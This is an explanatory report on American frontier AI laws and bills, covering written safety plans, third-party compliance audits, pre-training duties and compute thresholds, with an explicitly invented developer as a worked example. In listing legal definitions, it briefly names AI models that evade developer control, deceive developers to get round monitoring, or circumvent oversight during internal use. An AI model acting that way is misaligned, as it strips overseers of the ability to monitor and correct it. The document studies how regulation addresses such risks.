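# Mandatory Written Safety Plans and Third-Party Audits Before Training for Frontier AI Developers

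## Background: the two duties and the laws that contain them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024, legislators in several American states, and then in Congress, have tried to impose two duties on these companies. The first is to write and follow a safety plan describing how the company will look for the gravest dangers of its models and what it will do about them. The second is to hire an outside auditor to check whether the company is following its plan.

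The written safety plan is more widely accepted than the audit. California has required a plan since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will require one later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals up to June 2026, found some form of safety plan in all nine bills. Legislators in California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills before the final text, and Illinois is so far the only state to have enacted one.

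The plan is called a "safety and security protocol" in California's first bill and a "frontier AI framework" in the laws now enacted. This report uses "written safety plan" for both.

### A model's life in legal terms

A company starts a training run, tests the resulting model, usually uses it internally, and then releases it. It may train the model further after that. The legal definitions refer to stages in this process, and those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are typical.

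That Act defines a foundation model as one that learned from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took a total of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The training run is the computation in which software adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model, so every one of these laws has a clause on guarding them.

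The Illinois count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (more training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (more training by reward) or other material modification. A company can therefore cross the threshold by modifying an older model, even if no single run is that large.

These laws cover a company before it has a finished model. In Illinois, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a frontier model or "initiates the training of" one. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes California's definition as covering a person who has used "or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. The heavier duties, including the plan, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which California, New York and Illinois define as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar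 year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. The Illinois Act does not define internal use, but it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can research, develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company can therefore finish a model, run it internally for months and give it to outside testers before any duty that begins at deployment applies.

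The danger these laws target is catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
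- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a risk can count while the weights are still on the company's own servers. It excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Many common worries about AI, such as bias, fraud on an ordinary scale and lost jobs, fall outside it. The EU's rules are broader and, according to CSIS, cover harms such as infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

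### Evaluation, compliance audit, adequacy assessment, licence

Suppose a company commits in its plan not to release any new model that can give a novice real help in making a pathogen until filters block requests for that help.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a set of biology tasks and score the answers. The tester could work for the company, a contractor or a government institute.

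A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its safety plan or the statute requires. The auditor may never use the model herself. She reads test logs and release approvals to find out whether the company ran the biology tasks and whether the filters were on when it released the model. A company with a weak plan can pass such an audit if it followed that plan.

In an adequacy assessment, an assessor judges whether the rule was any good, including whether the filters are strong enough, whether "real help" is the right place to draw the line, and whether the company overlooked some other danger. This requires a standard, which is hard to write. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. There is no agreed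 method for quantifying either. The bill's "compliance audit" tests whether a developer kept to its own plan, while its separate "assessment" tests whether the plan, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate.

A licence is government permission that a company must have before it can go ahead. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls, but none of the American frontier laws enacted since then makes a model's training or release depend on a regulator's approval of its safety. The FRONTIER Act would license the private bodies that do the assessing, not the models. Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer could proceed unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and ordered a halt.

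Even careful writers confuse compliance audits with model evaluations. CSIS discusses California's abandoned audit clause and the Illinois audit duty under the heading of third-party model evaluations. But the California clause called for annual audits of developers' compliance "with their own safety protocols", according to an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The Illinois duty is also an audit of compliance, and neither provision would have required an outsider to test a model.

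The confusion is easy to make in the Illinois Act because it uses "third party" in two roles. The plan must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Separately, the developer must hire a third party for the yearly audit. Only the audit clause requires a company to hire anyone. The California and New York laws contain only the descriptive clause, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "self-described policy commitment".

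### From SB 1047 to AB 1

US efforts to impose these duties began with SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required a written plan before training and annual outside audits. The first audits were due in 2028 under an early draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, but in 2026 under the version the legislature passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency and third-party assessment.

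Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A July 2025 amendment added a duty to undergo annual compliance audits from 2030, which left time for an auditing industry to grow, but the duty was removed by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

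New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited this requirement as what California's law lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and a 2026 amendment brought it close to SB 53. The original bill had also required audits, but that requirement met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition" and was removed. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027.

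Summaries of the New York law disagree. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 100 casualties and a further test of $100 million in computing costs, but those figures come from the 2025 text. Latham & Watkins, writing nine days after the Illinois signing, treats the New York law's definitions as materially the same as California's.

Illinois went further than either. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (7 July according to Latham & Watkins), was the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits.

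Two weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress as H.R. 9925, with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July. Unlike the state laws, it defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A heavily funded company with relatively little revenue could therefore be subject to the federal duties but not to the plan and audit duties in Illinois. The adequacy assessment applies only to "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

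The bill would also stop states from imposing their own substantive duties for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause targets. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. A separate discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would displace state laws on model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December.

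In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws that deal with AI auditors but do not mandate audits. SB 813 creates a state process for designating "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, according to CIO Dive, creates a registry of AI auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary in its release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

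AB 1 was introduced on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session, and would rebuild SB 53 with stronger duties. According to *ASSURE Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, and large developers would have state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a reading of the bill's text, that it also lowers the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. Here too, developers would count as large based on their spending, in this case more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

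| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Written plan? | Outside audit? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed and vetoed, 2024 | Yes | Yes, annual | Never took effect; plan before training, audits from 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Yes, for large developers | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Yes, for large developers | No | From 1 January 2027 |
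| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes, for large developers | Yes, annual compliance audit | Plan and audit from 1 January 2028; registration from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | In committee | Yes, for large developers | Yes, annual compliance audit; also an adequacy assessment for very large developers | Plan and first audit one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |
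| AB 1 (California) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Yes, building on SB 53 | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | If enacted: risk assessment before internal use and before release |

### What starts when in Illinois

The Illinois Act sets two start dates. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency (section 18). From 1 January 2028, it must have a plan and retain an auditor every year (section 10), though a company that has only just become large gets 90 days' grace on the audit. Other duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, have no date of their own, so they begin when the Act as a whole takes effect, which both Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues put at 1 January 2027. Some law-firm notes mistakenly give 2028 as the start date of the whole Act.

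In 2027, a large developer that releases a model in Illinois must publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its plan, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a plan. This gap probably matters little, because California law already requires the same companies to have one.

The audit duty begins on the same day as the plan duty, so an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have almost no conduct under the plan duty to examine. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The first audits could easily go unpublished until late 2028 or later.

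### No enacted law requires an audit before training

No enacted law in the United States or the European Union requires an outside audit before a company trains a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws. California and New York require no audit, and Illinois requires one every year, regardless of what the company is training. CSIS notes that the text of the EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations either. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require third-party audits but is not close to approval.

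Illinois puts one condition on development itself. Under section 18, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing that disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement must identify the company's names, its addresses, its principal owners and three contact people, none of which concerns safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Under the final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nothing in the new chapter obliges anyone to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI model in the state.

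## What the written safety plan must say

Section 10 of the Illinois Act will require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan that covers all its frontier models and describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The ten match, almost word for word, the list in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains SB 53's plan requirement. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten in the same order, so a company can probably write one document for all three states.

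An auditor in Illinois can check more than the public can. The public has the published plan, the report that the company must publish with each new model, and the model itself. The auditor also gets the unredacted documents and any other material she reasonably needs.

### The ten elements

The numbers below are those the Illinois General Assembly used.

1. National standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer would name the documents it draws on, for instance guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Anyone can see whether the plan cites particular provisions or only drops the name. The Act does not oblige the company to adopt any one standard.

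2. Capability thresholds. The company writes down the level of dangerous ability that would make a model a catastrophic risk, perhaps in several tiers, and how it will find out whether a model has reached it. The company picks the levels. A reader can tell whether a threshold is a test score or just an adjective, and an auditor can compare it with the actual results.

3. Safeguards that follow from those results. Here a plan would pair each threshold with a measure, such as a filter on biology questions or a limit on who gets access. The public can test some of this directly, because anyone with an account can try out the filter on a released model. For safeguards inside the company, an auditor needs internal records.

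4. The decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The plan would describe who reviews the test results and safeguards, and who approves. An auditor would look for a dated approval and compare it with the release date. The Act does not define "extensively", which leaves the company to decide how much internal use calls for a review.

5. Outside assessors. One company might promise to hire testers for every major model, another to consult experts when it sees a need. There is a cross-check, since the report with each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

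6. Updates. The developer lists the events that would make it revise the plan. It also explains when a changed model counts as different enough to need a new public report, so the company itself draws the line that decides whether it owes the public one. An outsider can compare the company's announced model updates with the reports it published.

7. Security of unreleased model weights, against insiders as well as outsiders. Expect general language and redactions. An auditor could go through access lists and copying logs, but the public can check almost nothing until a theft comes to light. The states set no minimum here, whereas the EU's code of practice names kinds of attacker that a company must guard against, as Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, point out.

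8. Critical safety incidents. The Act's definition has four parts: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; access to, tampering with or theft of the weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does the same; and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A plan would describe how staff spot such events and who tells the state. An auditor could pick one event from the internal log and trace what happened to it.

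9. Internal governance. The developer would name a committee or an officer and explain how staff raise concerns. Illinois auditors must assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the plan. An organisation chart settles the first half of that. For the second, an auditor might look for an occasion when the officer delayed a launch.

10. Risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company would describe what its models may do on its own systems and how it monitors them. Customers and journalists see none of this. The state agency receives a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and an auditor could compare the summaries with the full assessments.

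All three lists leave out the conditions for switching a model off. SB 1047 would have required every plan to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training.

### Where California and New York differ

A California plan "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject. New York's legislators changed this to "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, while Illinois legislators kept California's wording. Kodama and Chen read New York's wording as a demand for more detailed plans, which seems right, though the statute does not define how much detail is enough. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring companies to send it their plans.

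Under element 8, California gives a company 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. A single plan for all three states has to meet the 72-hour deadline.

When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, she issued a memorandum objecting that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Yet an early print of the bill in the New York State Senate was more specific about the plan itself. It required plans detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them, and the amended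 law has no such clause.

### Three ways to make a plan bind

A duty to describe is the weakest kind of duty. A company breaks it by publishing nothing or leaving a subject out. If the company writes under element 5 that it consults outside experts "when useful", it has described its approach without committing to consult anyone.

All three state laws also require developers to follow their plans. Kodama and Chen advise laboratory staff that the commitments in a California plan are legally binding and that a breach can bring a fine. A company that promises to test every model before release and then skips one has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. It would not have broken this duty if it had never promised to test. Wording such as "will test" and "does not release" therefore creates obligations, while "aims to" and "may" create hardly any.

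The remaining method is a standard set from outside the company. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the plan to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of care. The developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A separate clause prohibited the company from releasing a model that posed such a risk, or from using it for much beyond training and evaluation. A company could therefore have followed its plan fully and still have broken the law.

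The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the plan;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the plan was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk.

Because a court would have compared each company's plan with its rivals' plans, the others' plans would have looked worse once one company adopted a better filter. If every company was lax, the court would have learned nothing from the comparison and would have had to rely on the other three factors.

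Section 4 of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), lists nine subjects for the plan, which are close to the states' ten. The bill has two kinds of outside standards. It has no separate item for internal use, though the plan must cover how the company decides whether to use a model internally. It also has no separate item for applying safeguards, although one item refers to "such mitigation" as if there were one. The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do, because it includes theft of the weights even if nobody gets hurt.

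Within 180 days of enactment, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for plans on each listed subject, and review them at least once a year. This differs significantly from the state laws. If the regulations required a plan to name its tests, a plan that didn't would be unlawful, even if the company followed it faithfully.

The other standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", under which the assessors of very large developers would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. If a $10 million filter would halve the chance of catastrophe, it would avert $500 million in expected losses, but the model passes without it. Under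 SB 1047's reasonable care standard, a court would very likely have asked why the company had not installed the filter. The federal test also tolerates more danger from a more useful model. The Under Secretary could correct for some of this by writing suitable minimum requirements.

### One clause on biological weapons, written twice

Larkmoor is an invented developer, and the test, the scores and the dates below are invented too. Its lawyers draft this clause for elements 2 to 4:

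> We take the risk of biological misuse seriously. Before releasing a frontier model, we run appropriate evaluations of its biological capabilities and apply safeguards proportionate to the risk. We may delay or limit a release where necessary.

Its safety team proposes another:

> Before we release a model, or let more than 100 employees use it, the evaluation team runs the Laboratory Assistance Test, version 3, on a copy without safety filters. If the model answers 60 percent or more of the 240 questions correctly, we do not release it until our biology filter blocks at least 98 percent of the 1,000 requests in our misuse set. Before release, the chief risk officer reads both results and signs the release form. We repeat the filter test every week. If the filter falls below 98 percent, the chief risk officer suspends outside access within 24 hours, and access stays off until the filter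 passes again.

The second version has a threshold (60 percent), a named test, a safeguard with a pass mark, a responsible officer and a stop condition. A year later, an auditor reviews Larkmoor's files.

| What the files show | Under the vague clause | Under the checkable clause |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 161 of 240 questions correctly (67 percent) | Larkmoor ran an evaluation; whether it was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion | The model was over the threshold, so the filter had to pass before release |
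| The filter blocked 965 of 1,000 requests | Larkmoor had a safeguard; whether it was "proportionate" is a matter of opinion | The filter failed, and the release broke the plan |
| Release on 3 March, signature on 5 March | No finding, because the clause requires no signature | The approval came two days late |
| No filter tests in June | No finding | Larkmoor missed its weekly tests, and nobody can tell whether it should have suspended access |

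An Illinois auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", and must describe and explain any material deviations. Under the checkable clause, she would surely report the March release as a material deviation, though she might treat the late signature as minor. She would probably find that Larkmoor had done what it promised under the vague clause.

Her only remaining objection would be that the vague clause contains no threshold. The Illinois audit covers all of section 10, including the duty to describe how the company defines its thresholds, so she could report the plan itself as deficient. Larkmoor could then fix this by adding a sentence saying that its experts set thresholds case by case.

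She can't tell from either clause whether 60 percent is the right threshold, whether the test measures what a real attacker would need, or whether the 1,000 requests resemble what an attacker would type. If Larkmoor had set its threshold at 95 percent, a model scoring 67 percent would have needed no filter, and no one would have had reason to ask whether the March release had one.

SB 1047 would have required something like the second version. Plans would have had to state their requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to readily verify compliance. None of the three enacted state laws repeats that clause, though New York's "in detail" comes closest.

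### Changing the plan

In all three states, a company must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days. The modification requires no outside approval or waiting period.

Larkmoor could therefore lower its threshold from 98 percent to 95 percent on 1 March, release the model on 3 March with a filter that blocks 96.5 percent, and publish the new threshold at the end of the month. It would argue that the release complied with the plan in force that day. An attorney general might answer that the company was bound by the version on its website. The statutes do not settle which version applies. The checkable clause still has an advantage, because Larkmoor would have to weaken it publicly and give a reason, whereas it could lower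 its standards under the vague clause without changing the text.

The Illinois and New York definitions leave "material" undefined. The FRONTIER Act defines a material modification as a significant change, including one in how the company assesses or mitigates catastrophic risk, and would require the Under Secretary to write criteria for recognising one. Under SB 1047, each plan had to describe the procedure for modifying it, and the developer had to keep records and dates of every revision. Section 10 of the Illinois Act does not require developers to keep old versions, which an auditor would need in order to tell which commitments applied on a given date.

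### Redactions and false statements

A company may black out parts of its published plan if necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Larkmoor could reasonably withhold its 1,000 misuse requests, since publishing them would help people get round the filter, but it would have a harder time justifying the removal of the 98 percent figure.

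The plan provisions in California and New York do not require a company to give the state its unredacted safety plan, and no auditor sees it either. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access on request. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But it would also let the company hide more from the public, because it adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, and most of a safety plan describes those mechanisms.

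The state laws also prohibit every frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its plan. Statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban is not limited to official documents, so a blog post or an interview could break it. If Larkmoor's chief executive told a reporter in April that the company had followed its plan in full, the checkable clause and the 965 blocked requests would be strong evidence that the statement was false. The statement "we take the risk of biological misuse very seriously" would be very hard to disprove.

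The federal ban would be narrower. It would apply only to statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, made in the reports that accompany new or substantially modified models, about subjects those reports must include. It would not apply to false claims in the plan itself.

### Should companies write their own standard?

The state laws let a company choose its own thresholds, tests and wording, then hold it liable if it breaks the commitments it wrote. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to promise little. Larkmoor's vague clause exposes it to almost no liability, whereas the checkable one could put it in breach after a single missed test. ARI, an advocacy group, wants a federal law to go further by letting agencies start a formal process to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The agencies could draw on best practices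 that emerge from companies' own commitments.

New York's legislators recognized part of the problem in the findings that open their law, where they wrote that the major developers already publish plans voluntarily but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. The law makes the plans' headings consistent but does much less to improve what companies write under them.

The argument for letting companies decide what their plans say is that AI is changing quickly. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others (Ziosi 2026), warns that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Companies also have much of the technical expertise. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims and legislators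 learn what to require next. The report acknowledges that SB 53 should not be the last word, and it lists the level of detail in plans among the choices California still has to make.

Events since 2025 suggest that numbers and lists written into a statute can date quickly. AB 1's author proposed cutting SB 53's computing threshold by a factor of ten when that law was little more than a year old. As Mowshowitz reads it, AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. A statute that had fixed a particular biology test and pass mark in 2024 could easily have aged worse.

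But a requirement to be specific does not go out of date in the same way. SB 1047's clause on objective, checkable requirements contained no numbers and named no test, so Larkmoor could have replaced version 3 of its test with version 4 at any time, provided that the plan stated which one it used. The speed of AI progress is a good reason to let companies choose the tests and numbers, but not to let them omit these from the plan, as California's and Illinois's wording arguably does.

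Even a specific plan could set its thresholds far too high, and only an outside standard addresses that. A reasonable care standard can keep up with the technology because a court compares each plan with those of rivals, but a company would not know for certain whether its plan was good enough until a judge ruled, possibly after a disaster. This is close to Hochul's complaint about specificity. With minimum requirements set by regulation, companies would know in advance. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to produce the first set through the ordinary federal process of public notice and comment, and would normally have to repeat that process for each substantive update. New York's office could try something more modest without new legislation by making a rule that defines "in detail".

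## Duties that apply before and during training

Larkmoor's checkable clause on biological misuse applies only once the company has a model to release or to share among its staff. By then, it has paid for the training run and the weights are on its servers. SB 1047 would have required developers to complete a list of steps before "beginning to initially train" a covered model. None of the state laws enacted since then contains such a list.

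Until 2027, a covered model would have been one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have counted, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

### What SB 1047 required before a run

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to do eight things before it started training:

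1. protect the model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-resourced attackers;
2. build the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
3. write and implement the safety plan;
4. put senior staff in charge of making employees and contractors follow it;
5. keep an unredacted copy, with dated revisions, for as long as the model was available and five years more;
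6. review the plan every year;
7. publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general;
8. take reasonable care to adopt any other measures needed to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

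The plan had to identify a testing procedure, so developers had to design tests for a model that did not exist yet. The tests had to address what might happen if someone modified the model after training or used it to create another covered model.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to ask any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model whether they planned to train one. The companies also had to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

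Developers would not have needed any official's approval to begin training. The attorney general would have received the redacted plan before the training run and could have asked a court for an injunction if the plan looked inadequate. But a developer that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The developer also had duties to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Within 30 days of the first such use or release, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance that included an assessment of the risk that following the plan would not be enough.

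The audit was a separate duty, tied to the calendar year rather than to the start of training. From 1 January 2026, a developer would have had to retain an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with all of these requirements. If Newsom had signed the bill and Larkmoor had started its first run on 1 February 2026, its plan, security and shutdown capability would have had to be in place by 31 January. But it could have waited to hire its auditor until December, when the model might already have been on sale for months. If the auditor then found that Larkmoor had written the plan in March, she would have reported a violation but could not have delayed the run.

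### What an auditor could check before a model exists

A legislature could still require an audit first. If Larkmoor's auditor arrived in January, she would find plenty to examine:

- **The plan.** She could check that it covers the model Larkmoor is about to train, and that it states thresholds and pass marks.
- **Security.** The servers already exist, so she could review access lists, hire people to try to break in, and see whether an attempt to copy a large file sets off an alarm.
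- **The test schedule.** It should show which tests Larkmoor will run, at what points in the run, and who will run them. If the plan relies on outside biologists, she could ask whether anyone has hired them.
- **Stop conditions.** Larkmoor should have written down which results would make it pause. She could ask the engineers to practise a halt on a smaller run.
- **Staffing.** The chief risk officer needs the authority to stop a run that costs more than $100 million, and the auditor could ask whom that officer reports to.
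- **The capability forecast.** This is the company's estimate of what the model will be able to do. She could check its date and method, and how the company's previous forecasts turned out.

She could not find out whether the model will answer 60 percent of the questions on the Laboratory Assistance Test, or whether the biology filter will stop 98 percent of misuse requests when attached to this model. An adequacy assessment at this stage would therefore depend on the forecast. If the forecast is too low, every safeguard the company based on it may be too weak.

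### How well developers can forecast capabilities

Developers can forecast a language model's loss well. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of a text during its original training run, and it falls smoothly as computing power grows. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, though it left out the 15 hardest problems.

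A safety team cannot tell from a model's loss whether the model can help someone grow a virus. The team needs to forecast scores on particular tasks, and those forecasts have been much less accurate than forecasts of loss. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. His forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score over a large collection of hard tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks.

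In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer changes fairly predictably, but its score also depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer, which is harder to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes to the experimental setup could alter the pattern completely.

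Suppose Larkmoor had forecast a score of 52 percent on its biology test, and the model then scored 67 percent. The 15-point error is slightly smaller than Owen's average for a single task, but the forecast would have been below the 60 percent threshold while the actual score was above it. These studies also mostly measured what models learn in the original training run. Reinforcement learning and access to tools can add abilities afterwards, so forecasts for today's agents are probably even less reliable.

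A forecast this rough can still be useful if the company leaves a margin. Larkmoor could promise to prepare its biology filter before the run whenever the forecast comes within 20 points of the threshold, and an auditor could check that in January.

### When a run crosses the threshold

The usual estimate of the computing power used in a training run, in operations, is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model's weights) times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

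Take a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26 in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Some months later the company gives the model a round of reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10^25 operations:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The state laws and the federal bill count the original run and the later training together. That total passed the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning, so the company now has a frontier model.

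On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the original run takes 26 days and the reinforcement learning takes nearly six more. The model crosses the threshold for a frontier model on the 29th day. If a law required an audit "before training", that could mean before day 1, when the company may have had no plan to cross the threshold, or before the reinforcement learning, when most of the training is over. It is unlikely to mean day 29, which falls partway through the reinforcement learning and doesn't mark a new stage of training.

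SB 1047 would have worked badly for this example. Its definition of fine-tuning applied only to further training of a covered model, which this one was not. The reinforcement learning also fell below the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A company could have argued that these were two separate training runs, neither large enough to count. The attorney general would have answered that they were one training process and that the company should have had its plan ready before day 1.

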